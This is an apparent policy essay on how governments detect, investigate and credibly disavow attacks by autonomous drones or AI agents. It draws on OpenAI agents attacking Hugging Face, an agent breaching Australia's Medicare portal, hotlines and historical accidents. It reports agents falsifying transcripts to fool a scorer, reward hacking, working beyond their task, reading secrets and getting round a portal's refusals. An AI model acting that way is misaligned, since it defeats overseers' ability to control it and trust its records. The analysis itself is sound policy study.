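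A long delay is more dangerous when the victim notices the attack before the owner knows its system was responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, but OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. For at least four days, OpenAI could not have disavowed an attack that Hugging Face already knew about. If they had been hostile states, the injured one would have been choosing its response while the other sincerely denied involvement. The delay in the Medicare case was less dangerous because Australia did not know about the breach for most of the summer, so it had nothing to retaliate against during that time.

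### When the records are unreliable

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, it could consult records of their actions, including the reasoning text they generated as they worked. Few investigators of a military accident will have such extensive records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how hard these records were to use. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

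About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that agents had altered other records without leaving a trace. The agents were trying to fool their test's automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. They did not have an accident investigation in mind, but accident investigators later needed the records they falsified.

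Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and they did not include times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct. A similar gap in the drone's log could make it impossible to tell whether the drone fired in the sixth hour, when it had permission, or in the seventh, when it did not.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit a change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR saw no specific case in which the model lied but was not confident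 that it would have noticed one. The investigators still thought they could not have done the job in the time available without AI.

According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events and tried to analyze them with leading AI models, but complained that the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

The log of a single drone flight is much shorter than 1,300 transcripts, and a team of engineers could read it without AI. The logs from a swarm of several hundred drones that exchange messages would be closer to the OpenAI case. A government with an hour to answer its neighbour would then have to choose between a quick AI summary it cannot fully check and a careful human reading that comes too late.

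### Why it fired, and whether it will happen again

The neighbour will want to know whether its other boats are safe, which depends on why the drone fired. Investigators have to distinguish between at least four explanations.

| Explanation | What the government can truthfully say | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Operator error | One of our people made a mistake | Low once that person is off duty, unless the training or the controls invite the mistake |
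| Malfunction | Our equipment failed | Low for a broken part in one drone, high for a fault in the design or code |
| Enemy intrusion or spoofing | Somebody else made our weapon fire | High until engineers close the way in, and the intruder can pick the moment |
| A system pursuing something other than its orders | It did something we never asked for, and we may not yet know why | High wherever similar conditions arise, until a change in training demonstrably works |

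Operator error is the most convenient explanation for a government, because it confines the problem to one person who can be removed. Iran blamed the missile operator for the downing of Flight 752, an explanation the Canadian investigators thought too narrow. If a badly designed screen led one operator to select the wrong boat, the next operator may well make the same mistake.

A government that names a cause too early may have to change its account. India's two explanations of the BrahMos launch may both have been honest, since a technical fault and a careless procedure can contribute to the same accident, but the change gave suspicious Pakistanis an inconsistency to cite.

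A government may be tempted to blame an enemy intrusion because this shifts responsibility to a third party, but the claim is difficult to prove. A skilled intruder may leave no evidence, so an inspection that finds nothing cannot rule one out. The government also has to admit that an outsider can fire its weapons, which may alarm the neighbour more than a broken sensor would. The accusation brings a third government into the crisis, and that government will deny it.

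When a system pursues something other than its orders, investigators have no broken part or intruder to find. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding good results, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. The agents' reasoning text showed that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. Similarly, a military drone trained in simulation to keep boats out of an area might learn to score well by firing before a boat reached the boundary, and engineers could test every part of the drone without finding a fault.

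If a system keeps trying to get past a barrier, that suggests it was pursuing a goal or an intruder was directing it. A simple malfunction, such as a stuck valve, would not produce attempts to find another route. In the Medicare case, Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and that the agent had found a way round, according to Jose and Thomas.

Finding the underlying cause takes far longer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In a crisis, a government will therefore have to make a statement before it knows the cause. It can truthfully say that it did not order the attack and has grounded the drone, but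 it has little basis for promising that nothing similar will happen again.

OpenAI's first repair shows how quickly such a promise can fail. Its engineers removed the weaknesses they knew about and brought the rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents used it to reach the public internet by another route. Anyone at OpenAI who had announced on 6 July that the problem was solved would have believed it, but would have been proved wrong within two days.

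### Relieving a commander and recalling software

Malinovsky reprimanded General Pliyev 21 hours and 40 minutes after the U-2 went down. He could have gone further and replaced Pliyev with another officer. Dismissing a commander makes sense because his rashness is largely his own, and a foreign government can easily understand the gesture.

Taking one drone out of service achieves much less. If the fault is in the software, every drone running the same version may share it, and the government has to ground them all. Some may be guarding its coast during the crisis that the attack caused. The military will argue for keeping them in the air until somebody proves that they all have the fault, and this dispute can delay the grounding for as long as it lasts.

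A recall order can reach a whole fleet in seconds if the links work. Suppose a navy has 40 drones in the air and its order has a 95% chance of reaching each one. If the links fail independently, the order has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of reaching all 40, and on average two drones carry on. Jamming, though, would more likely cut off a group of drones in one place. The drone that needs stopping may also be the hardest to reach, because the Pentagon lists lost communications among the causes of unintended engagements.

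OpenAI faced no jamming and controlled the systems the agents were running on, but it still needed 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert on 19 July to begin stopping the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible for the attack. On 29 July they found and shut down another version they had missed. A government that had assured its neighbour on 23 July that every such system was off would have had to correct itself six days later.

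Shutting down a system also leaves its effects in place. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Armed drones that share target lists could cause a similar problem. If the faulty drone had already marked the neighbour's patrol boats as hostile, grounding it would leave the boats on the other drones' lists.

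### How far the civilian delays carry over

OpenAI's agents were not weapons, and the delays in noticing what they did are probably longer than an armed force would take to notice an attack. A missile strike that kills three sailors is much easier to notice than the copying of a table of health statistics. An air force also has far fewer drones to watch than OpenAI has test runs, and it watches them because they are armed. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the agents that attacked Hugging Face so that it could measure their capabilities. An armed force has no such reason to reduce the safeguards on a drone on patrol.

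Identification could easily take longer in a military case. OpenAI had working links and extensive records, and Hugging Face compared evidence with it on the day it asked. A government in a crisis may be dealing with a drone at the bottom of the sea, an enemy jamming its communications and a victim that refuses to talk. Hugging Face's nine days are a poor estimate of how long an armed force would take to notice a drone strike, but the difficulty of finding the cause applies fairly well to military cases.

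The delays apply best to military agents that break into foreign networks, because these work much like OpenAI's agents and their intrusions can stay hidden for just as long. A civilian agent could also set off a crisis between states by itself. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how, if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". If the agents belonged to a private company, the government would first have to learn from the company what they had done. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent entered a government's system, and the company held that information for at least 29 days before telling that government.

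## How a disavowal is sent, and when it is believed

Once officials know that their drone fired without orders, they have to reach the person who controls the neighbour's response and convince that person it was unauthorized. Since 1962, technology has cut the time such a message takes to arrive from half a day to minutes, but it has done much less to make the message convincing.

### From half a day to a few minutes

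On 26 October 1962, the day before the two U-2 incidents, Khrushchev wrote Kennedy a long private letter that suggested a way out of the crisis. The American embassy in Moscow received it late that afternoon, then translated it, enciphered it and cabled it in sections. The last section reached Washington at about nine in the evening local time, about eleven hours after the embassy received the letter. Soviet diplomats in Washington also had slow communications. Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that he handed his enciphered cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle and could only hope that the young man rode straight back to his office.

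If Khrushchev had decided to disavow the U-2 shootdown as soon as he had Malinovsky's report, and had sent his message by the same route, it would have reached Kennedy more than 27 hours after the missile hit the plane. Khrushchev saved time on 28 October by having Radio Moscow read out his agreement to remove the missiles from Cuba, but a public broadcast is a poor way to admit that a general has exceeded his orders.

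The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The link used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Operators on each side typed in their own language, and the text went by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Text suited the purpose better than speech because a leader listening to an interpreter may mishear and feels he has to answer at once.

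President Lyndon Johnson used the link on 8 June 1967, when the US Sixth Fleet was sending aircraft to help the *Liberty*. Soviet forces watching the fleet could have mistaken the aircraft for an American strike on Egypt. At 11:17 Washington time Johnson messaged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate an attack on an American ship and had no other purpose. About an hour later Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Johnson's task was easy because he was explaining something he had ordered, before it could do any harm, and had nothing to hide.

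In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that included a rule for unauthorized acts. Each must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The state that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Notifying the other side and stopping the weapon therefore run in parallel, as in the time budget. Because the rule also covers unexplained incidents, a government must give notice before its investigators have finished.

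The agreement also requires each side to notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference with those systems, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. That gives a government facing a false alarm a recognized way to ask about it before acting.

None of this would help with the patrol boat. The 1971 duty covers only nuclear weapons and binds only two states. It also doesn't define "immediately" in minutes or set a penalty for silence. India and Pakistan had both a notification agreement and a military hotline in 2022, but India still did not explain the BrahMos launch to Pakistan for two days.

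### Calls that nobody takes

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon said it immediately asked for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China declined.

Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has cited this refusal to question the value of the US–China military hotline. She says in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that junior Chinese officers have no power to take the initiative with their American counterparts. Nobody in the system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, and this "may take days if not longer". If she is right, a faster line would not shorten the delay, because the delay comes from the time the receiving side takes to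 decide on its position.

Governments can also close a line when they most need it. Beijing suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a UA.News article relaying a South China Morning Post report. During those 15 months, an American or Chinese commander who needed to explain a stray shot would have had to use another channel.

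Refusing a call can be rational, because a leader who answers has to say something and may not yet know what his own forces have done. He may also suspect that the caller wants to buy time while a second wave of aircraft approaches. Leaders outside China have also avoided making contact. Kennedy knew about the Chukotka flight for about a day and preferred to wait for a complaint.

The two governments tried again at their September 2026 summit in Washington, where they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working group on the subject first met on 2–3 November, also in Washington, led by Cynthia Karras, a Pentagon official responsible for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army. According to UA.News, they discussed additional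 channels and ways to exchange information promptly, and the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. The number of channels matters less than whether a duty officer in Beijing may answer a call without waiting for the leadership. That depends on internal Chinese rules, which a memorandum might not change.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The same September summit produced a separate agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese foreign ministry called it a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", and that the White House used similar words but wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News.

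The channel was still a plan in November. On the 10th the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a gala in New York that the US and China intended to establish a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

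They have another chance in December. Trump has said that Xi will come to the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's report from the start of that month, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

It is undecided what the channel would carry. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times before Shenzhen, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious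 physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would qualify under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's, because the agent seems to have done little damage. A low threshold would produce many calls, which recipients would learn to treat as routine, while under a high one a government may spend its first hours arguing about whether the incident is serious enough to report.

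A drone attack on a patrol boat might not clearly belong to one channel. Officials could use the line between the defence ministries because it is a military incident, or the AI channel because the cause lies in software. Unless the two governments agree beforehand which to use, officials could lose time choosing, or could call both and have the two recipients give their leaders different accounts.

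Speed is just as unsettled. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident touching nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo thought each end would need some dedicated technical staff. These requirements conflict slightly, since engineers can judge a log file but are unlikely to have direct access to a president.

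Even with a perfect line, a government can't disavow an incident it doesn't know about. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that Washington could be in this position. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, and the voluntary White House accord of September sets no reporting deadline. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might therefore call Washington about it before the company did. China's government has broad authority over its technology companies, but it divides their supervision among several ministries and agencies.

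### What Sisson, Jiang and LaRoche propose

Shortly before the September summit, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals, summarized in The Straits Times, that grew out of a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on its strategically important infrastructure, because the country under attack may not be able to tell whether someone ordered the attack or the system malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or came under an intruder's control.

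Jiang would forbid AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could use the phrase while allowing their machines very different degrees of autonomy.

He argues for a dedicated military hotline because one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity on its network, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. Over a hotline, a government could tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Saying that it is still under investigation could serve as the early request to hold fire, because a government can truthfully say so within minutes.

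If retaliation is also automatic, however, then at the speed Jiang himself describes, a hotline call would arrive after it has happened. His red lines would work better in that case, because they would prevent some of the attacks that a caller would have to explain.

Red lines would also change what a disavowal means. Suppose both governments had promised that no AI system would attack nuclear command networks without a human order. If one government's system then attacked such a network, that government could not blame the machine without admitting it had broken its promise. This would discourage false disavowals, but it would also make true ones more embarrassing, so a government might say nothing even when the attack was unauthorized.

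Neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed the proposals. However, Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Christopher LaRoche discussed the civilian side in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction" for cases like OpenAI's hacks. His doubt about how either government would reassure the other remains, because Washington would still have to decide whether what Beijing told it over a hotline was true.

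### Why "we did not mean it" is cheap

A government that ordered the attack on the patrol boat would send the same denial as one that did not, so the denial alone provides almost no evidence that the attack was unauthorized.

A little arithmetic makes this precise. Call the odds of an accident the probability that it was one divided by the probability that it was not. Then

odds after the message = odds before it × (share of honest governments that would send it ÷ share of lying governments that would send it)

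Suppose the neighbour thinks an accident and an order are equally likely, so the odds of an accident are 1 to 1. If 95 in 100 honest governments would deny intent, and 90 in 100 lying ones would too, a denial multiplies the odds by 1.06 and raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 51%. If 80 in 100 honest governments would ground their whole drone fleet, but only 10 in 100 lying ones would, grounding the fleet multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to 89%.

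The other side's initial estimate of the chance of an accident matters as much as the signal. A neighbour that started at only 10% would rise to 47% after the same grounding, and might still shoot. In 1967, Washington started with a high estimate because Israel was a friendly country. Two rivals in a dispute over a sea border would start with much lower ones.

Blaming a machine is an especially convenient way for a government to deny responsibility. If it blames an officer, it has to identify him, and an officer, unlike software, may publicly dispute the government's account to protect his career, with help from friends or a lawyer. Real accidents also make a false denial more plausible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at the company intending it, a claim that a system had exceeded its task no longer sounded far-fetched.

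A government that blames its drone tells its own troops, its foreign customers and its enemies that the drone is unreliable, and it invites the question of why the others are still flying. This damage is real but modest compared with the harm of admitting an act of war, so a state that wanted to test a neighbour's defences could use the excuse several times before anyone lost patience. By then the neighbour would think an accident less likely from the start, and because of the earlier lies it would be less inclined to believe the next honest government whose drone malfunctioned.

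A false claim in a disavowal can discredit the true ones. The day before the Americans shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023, China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials were sure it was a surveillance balloon and dismissed the explanation. General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs at the time, later told CBS News that high winds had apparently taken it off its route. China may well have been telling the truth about the wind, but it did so in the same statement as a claim that American intelligence could contradict.

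### The embassy in Belgrade

The best-documented failure of this kind began on the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. An American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 other people. The American government said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. If so, this was an authorized attack on the wrong target, like the Israeli attack on the *Liberty*.

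President Bill Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake within a day and apologized publicly within three. He also tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president. The two countries had set up a direct line between their presidents the year before, but Jiang did not take a call from Clinton until 14 May. By then, crowds in Beijing had besieged the American embassy and thrown stones at it, and China had broken off military contacts.

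China demanded an official apology, a full investigation, prompt disclosure of the results and severe punishment of those responsible. On 17 June, nearly six weeks after the bombing, Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, gave the Chinese government a detailed account in Beijing. Intelligence officers had started from a street address for the arms agency and estimated its position on the map with a method unsuited to aiming bombs. The databases that should have caught the error still showed the embassy at its old address, which it had left in 1996. One officer had raised doubts about the target, but they had not stopped the strike.

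China's foreign ministry rejected the account as unconvincing. The United States paid 4.5 million dollars to the families and the injured, and that December it agreed to pay 28 million for the building. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. China took the money and never publicly accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

The American account was true, but it may have failed partly because it was implausible. Chinese officials knew that the United States had the best satellites and the most accurate bombs in the world, yet it blamed an out-of-date map. All five bombs had also hit the building the crew had aimed at. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described a general tendency to see other governments as more centralized and better coordinated than they are. Officials see the confusion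 inside their own government, but only the results of confusion in others.

This suggests that automated attacks will be hard to disavow convincingly. A government that has spent years advertising how precisely its drones tell a gunboat from a fishing boat will have trouble persuading anyone that one of them confused the two. Other governments are more likely to take an error for a deliberate attack when the equipment seems accurate.

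China did not respond to the bombing with force, although it had not accepted any explanation for it. Its military options were poor because it had no forces near the Balkans and the United States was far stronger. A neighbour whose drones are already flying over the same waters has better options for responding with force.

### What would make a disavowal costly

A costly signal is an act that supports a statement because a lying government would be unwilling to do it. Even a large sacrifice proves nothing if a liar could make it as easily as an honest government. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished losses that a government takes at once from those it suffers only if it goes back on its word. Grounding a fleet mostly imposes immediate losses. Publicly promising to keep it grounded until a neutral engineer has cleared it adds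 a penalty for breaking that promise.

Four steps are open to the drone's government.

| Step | Why a liar would hesitate | Price in secrecy | Price in readiness | When the neighbour can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt every system of the type | It needs them for its next attack | Low: reveals which units share the software | High: patrols stop in the middle of a crisis | Minutes to hours for aircraft; perhaps never for software agents |
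| Share the logs | They may contain the order | High: sensor ranges, rules for choosing targets | Moderate: the neighbour learns how to evade the drones | Hours to days |
| Pay compensation | Little reason if it is rich | Almost none | None | Months or years |
| Accept inspection | Inspectors may find the order | Very high: software, command records, bases | Moderate: drones and staff tied up | Weeks |

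Halting every system of the same type is the only step a government can comfortably complete in the hour or two available. An honest government has reason to do so because the next drone may have the same fault, whereas a government planning a campaign would be giving up the means to carry it out. The neighbour can use its own radar to watch the drones return. It has no such check on software agents that break into networks, because nobody outside can see that a program has stopped running.

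Halting also fails to expose a government that ordered a single attack and lies about it. If it wanted only to sink one boat and see what happened, it can ground its drones afterwards without giving up anything it needed. The neighbour can therefore infer from the halt that no more attacks are coming today, which may be enough to keep it from firing, but it can infer much less about whether somebody ordered the first one.

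The military risk of grounding every drone is easy to underestimate. If 40 drones guard the coast and all of them land, the neighbour or a third country could exploit the gap. The navy could send up crewed aircraft instead, but the neighbour may read the sudden appearance of fighters as preparation for war. A partial halt, such as withdrawing every drone to 50 kilometres from the border, is less risky but also less convincing.

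If the neighbour trusted the drone's logs, they could settle what halting cannot. But a full log would reveal how far the drone's cameras can see and what made it classify a boat as hostile, which the neighbour's navy could use in the next crisis. The government could release only the track and firing record of the one flight, but the neighbour would wonder about the rest and would also suspect forgery. To reduce that suspicion, the government could lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, with a neutral third party as the drone records the log. The fingerprint would show that nobody had edited the log after the attack, but it couldn't show that the log had been accurate to begin with, which was part of METR's difficulty with OpenAI's transcripts.

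Compensation is the weakest evidence of innocence because the sum can be trivial for the government paying it. The 4.5 million dollars the United States agreed to pay in 1999 to the victims of its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a negligible part of its budget. Compensation is also slow. Israel attacked the USS *Liberty* in 1967, paid the families of the dead in 1968, and settled the claim for the ship itself only in 1980. A prompt promise to pay is still useful because it lets the injured government show its public that it has obtained something without retaliating.

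Inspection would be the most convincing evidence, but it is also the least likely to be allowed. Few armed forces would let a rival's engineers read the source code of a weapon they may one day use against that rival. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry into the BrahMos launch, but India investigated on its own. A neutral state could supply the inspectors, but the two governments would have to agree on which state during the crisis.

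The most convincing of these steps take the longest, so they work poorly as alternatives, but a government can take them in sequence. It can ground the drones in the first half hour and, in the call announcing this, promise to hand over the flight record by six in the evening. The promise is easy to make, but it gives the neighbour a reason to wait, because it will learn something at a specific hour.

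### Experiments on belief

There is little direct evidence on how people treat an accident that a foreign government blames on AI. The nearest simulation is *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) treated each other's accidents as deliberate aggression. In each turn, a model announced an intended action and separately chose an actual one, so its opponent could compare the two. An accident made the action more severe than the model had chosen.

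The design puts the opponent in the neighbour's position. The opponent sees an act that goes beyond the announcement and has to decide whether the cause was deceit or error. No model disavowed its accidents, so the games measure only how a rival interprets an accident that is never disavowed.

Researchers working with human subjects have mostly studied whom people blame. James Igoe Walsh's *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015) reports a survey experiment in which respondents read about military operations that went wrong. When an autonomous weapon was involved, they also blamed its designers and programmers, but they still held political and military leaders responsible. If foreign publics react the same way, many people will believe a leader who says "the machine did it" and blame him anyway.

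A neighbouring state can, however, hold the drone's government fully responsible for the deaths and still accept that no one ordered them. Of these two judgments, only the second bears on whether to expect more attacks. An experiment on whether players believe the strike was unordered would need officers or officials as players, and the strike would have to look the same and be followed by the same denial in every game. The fleet would be grounded in some games and still flying in others.

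## How much time automated engagement leaves

The time leaders have to disavow an unauthorized attack depends on how quickly the other side responds. Warnings about war at machine speed often fail to distinguish the speed of the response from the speed of the attack. If the missile that hit Major Anderson's U-2 in 1962 had flown ten times as fast, Khrushchev would have had practically the same amount of time to explain.

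That time has four terms, all of which belong to the injured state:

time available = noticing + deciding + preparing + recallable travel

Recallable travel is the part of the reply's journey during which somebody can still turn it back. Suppose the drone picks out the patrol boat and hits it within 200 milliseconds. The neighbour's navy learns of the loss after 20 minutes, its cabinet takes two hours to decide on an air strike, the crews need 30 minutes to prepare, and the aircraft fly for 20 minutes before releasing their bombs. The drone's government has three hours and ten minutes to detect and disavow the attack. It would have had just as long if a sailor had spent five minutes aiming the shot by hand. But if the neighbour's own drones return fire automatically, the government has only a few seconds, whether a person or a machine fired first.

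A fast attack can still indirectly shorten the time leaders have by doing more damage. A neighbour that loses forty boats to a swarm in a minute has more reason to hurry than one that loses a single boat to a drone, because it may fear losing the ability to retaliate at all.

### Self-defence in seconds

Armed forces automated their close defences first because crews have so little time to respond at short range. Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted ships with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving the shot. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at five metres only once it clears the horizon, about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in just over 90 seconds, and at 800 metres a second, in 35. A crew that wants time for a second attempt has to fire the first shot well before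 the missile arrives.

The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) exempts many of these defences from its strictest check, a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The exemption covers supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed vehicles, as long as they engage equipment rather than people. It also covers supervised systems that defend deployed drones. The Pentagon can therefore field, without this review, the automated defences most likely to respond to a stray shot at sea.

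An interceptor that hits an incoming missile does little to escalate a crisis, because it destroys a weapon and harms nobody in the other country. It becomes dangerous when it hits an aircraft carrying people that was mistaken for a missile.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire automatically or only on its operators' command. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

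On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself as friendly. The battery's crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's because some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, they had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. In the inquiry's view, if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

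A person supervised that shot, but the crew had no independent way to check the label on their screen in the one minute they had. They could test it only by waiting, which meant risking their lives on the chance that the system was wrong.

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an Iraqi radar and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt no one. Although a human decided to fire, the battery had no time to explain. A person who thinks he is about to die can act nearly as quickly as an automated system, so keeping a human in the loop does not by itself guarantee a pause.

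On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes that an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The officer meant only to prepare for a decision about firing, but the battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

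The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched few ballistic missiles, and there were many friendly aircraft in the air.

Slower, human-run defences make the same mistake. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Task & Purpose. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* puts both of the ship's shots between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. One destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other passed within two plane lengths of the second jet. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that the supposed missile had the blue marking of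 a friendly aircraft, and soon someone on the radio demanded that the ship "stop shooting at us". The correct information was available within the fleet, but there was about a minute to get it to the people who needed it.

None of these shootdowns led the victims' governments to retaliate, because the victims were allies or compatriots. Two rivals would also have had only seconds to act, but without the goodwill that made retaliation unlikely.

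### Counter-attack across a theatre

A wider reply, which targets the other side's launchers, radars, ships and bases, is normally ordered by a person and usually takes minutes or hours. Counter-battery radars, for example, can calculate where a shell came from before it lands, and a well-drilled artillery unit can return fire within minutes.

The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. These accounts are in tension, but both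 can be true because the doctrine passage concerns the future.

In October 2026 the US Army's acting secretary ordered the service to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The phrase could mean anything from a launcher that drives itself to software that decides when to shoot, and only the second would shorten the time available by much.

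Software already helps militaries prepare strikes faster. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, it generated hundreds of strike coordinates, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, *Air Force Times* reported, citing *The Washington Post*. The campaign was a planned offensive, not a response to a surprise attack, and the figures don't show that any weapon fired without human approval. But a government that can assemble a target list this quickly no longer has to wait hours for one after an attack, so if its leaders are inclined to retaliate, their own decision is the slowest remaining step.

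### Strategic retaliation

The best-known automated nuclear response system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the sequence that most accounts describe. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the Soviet General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

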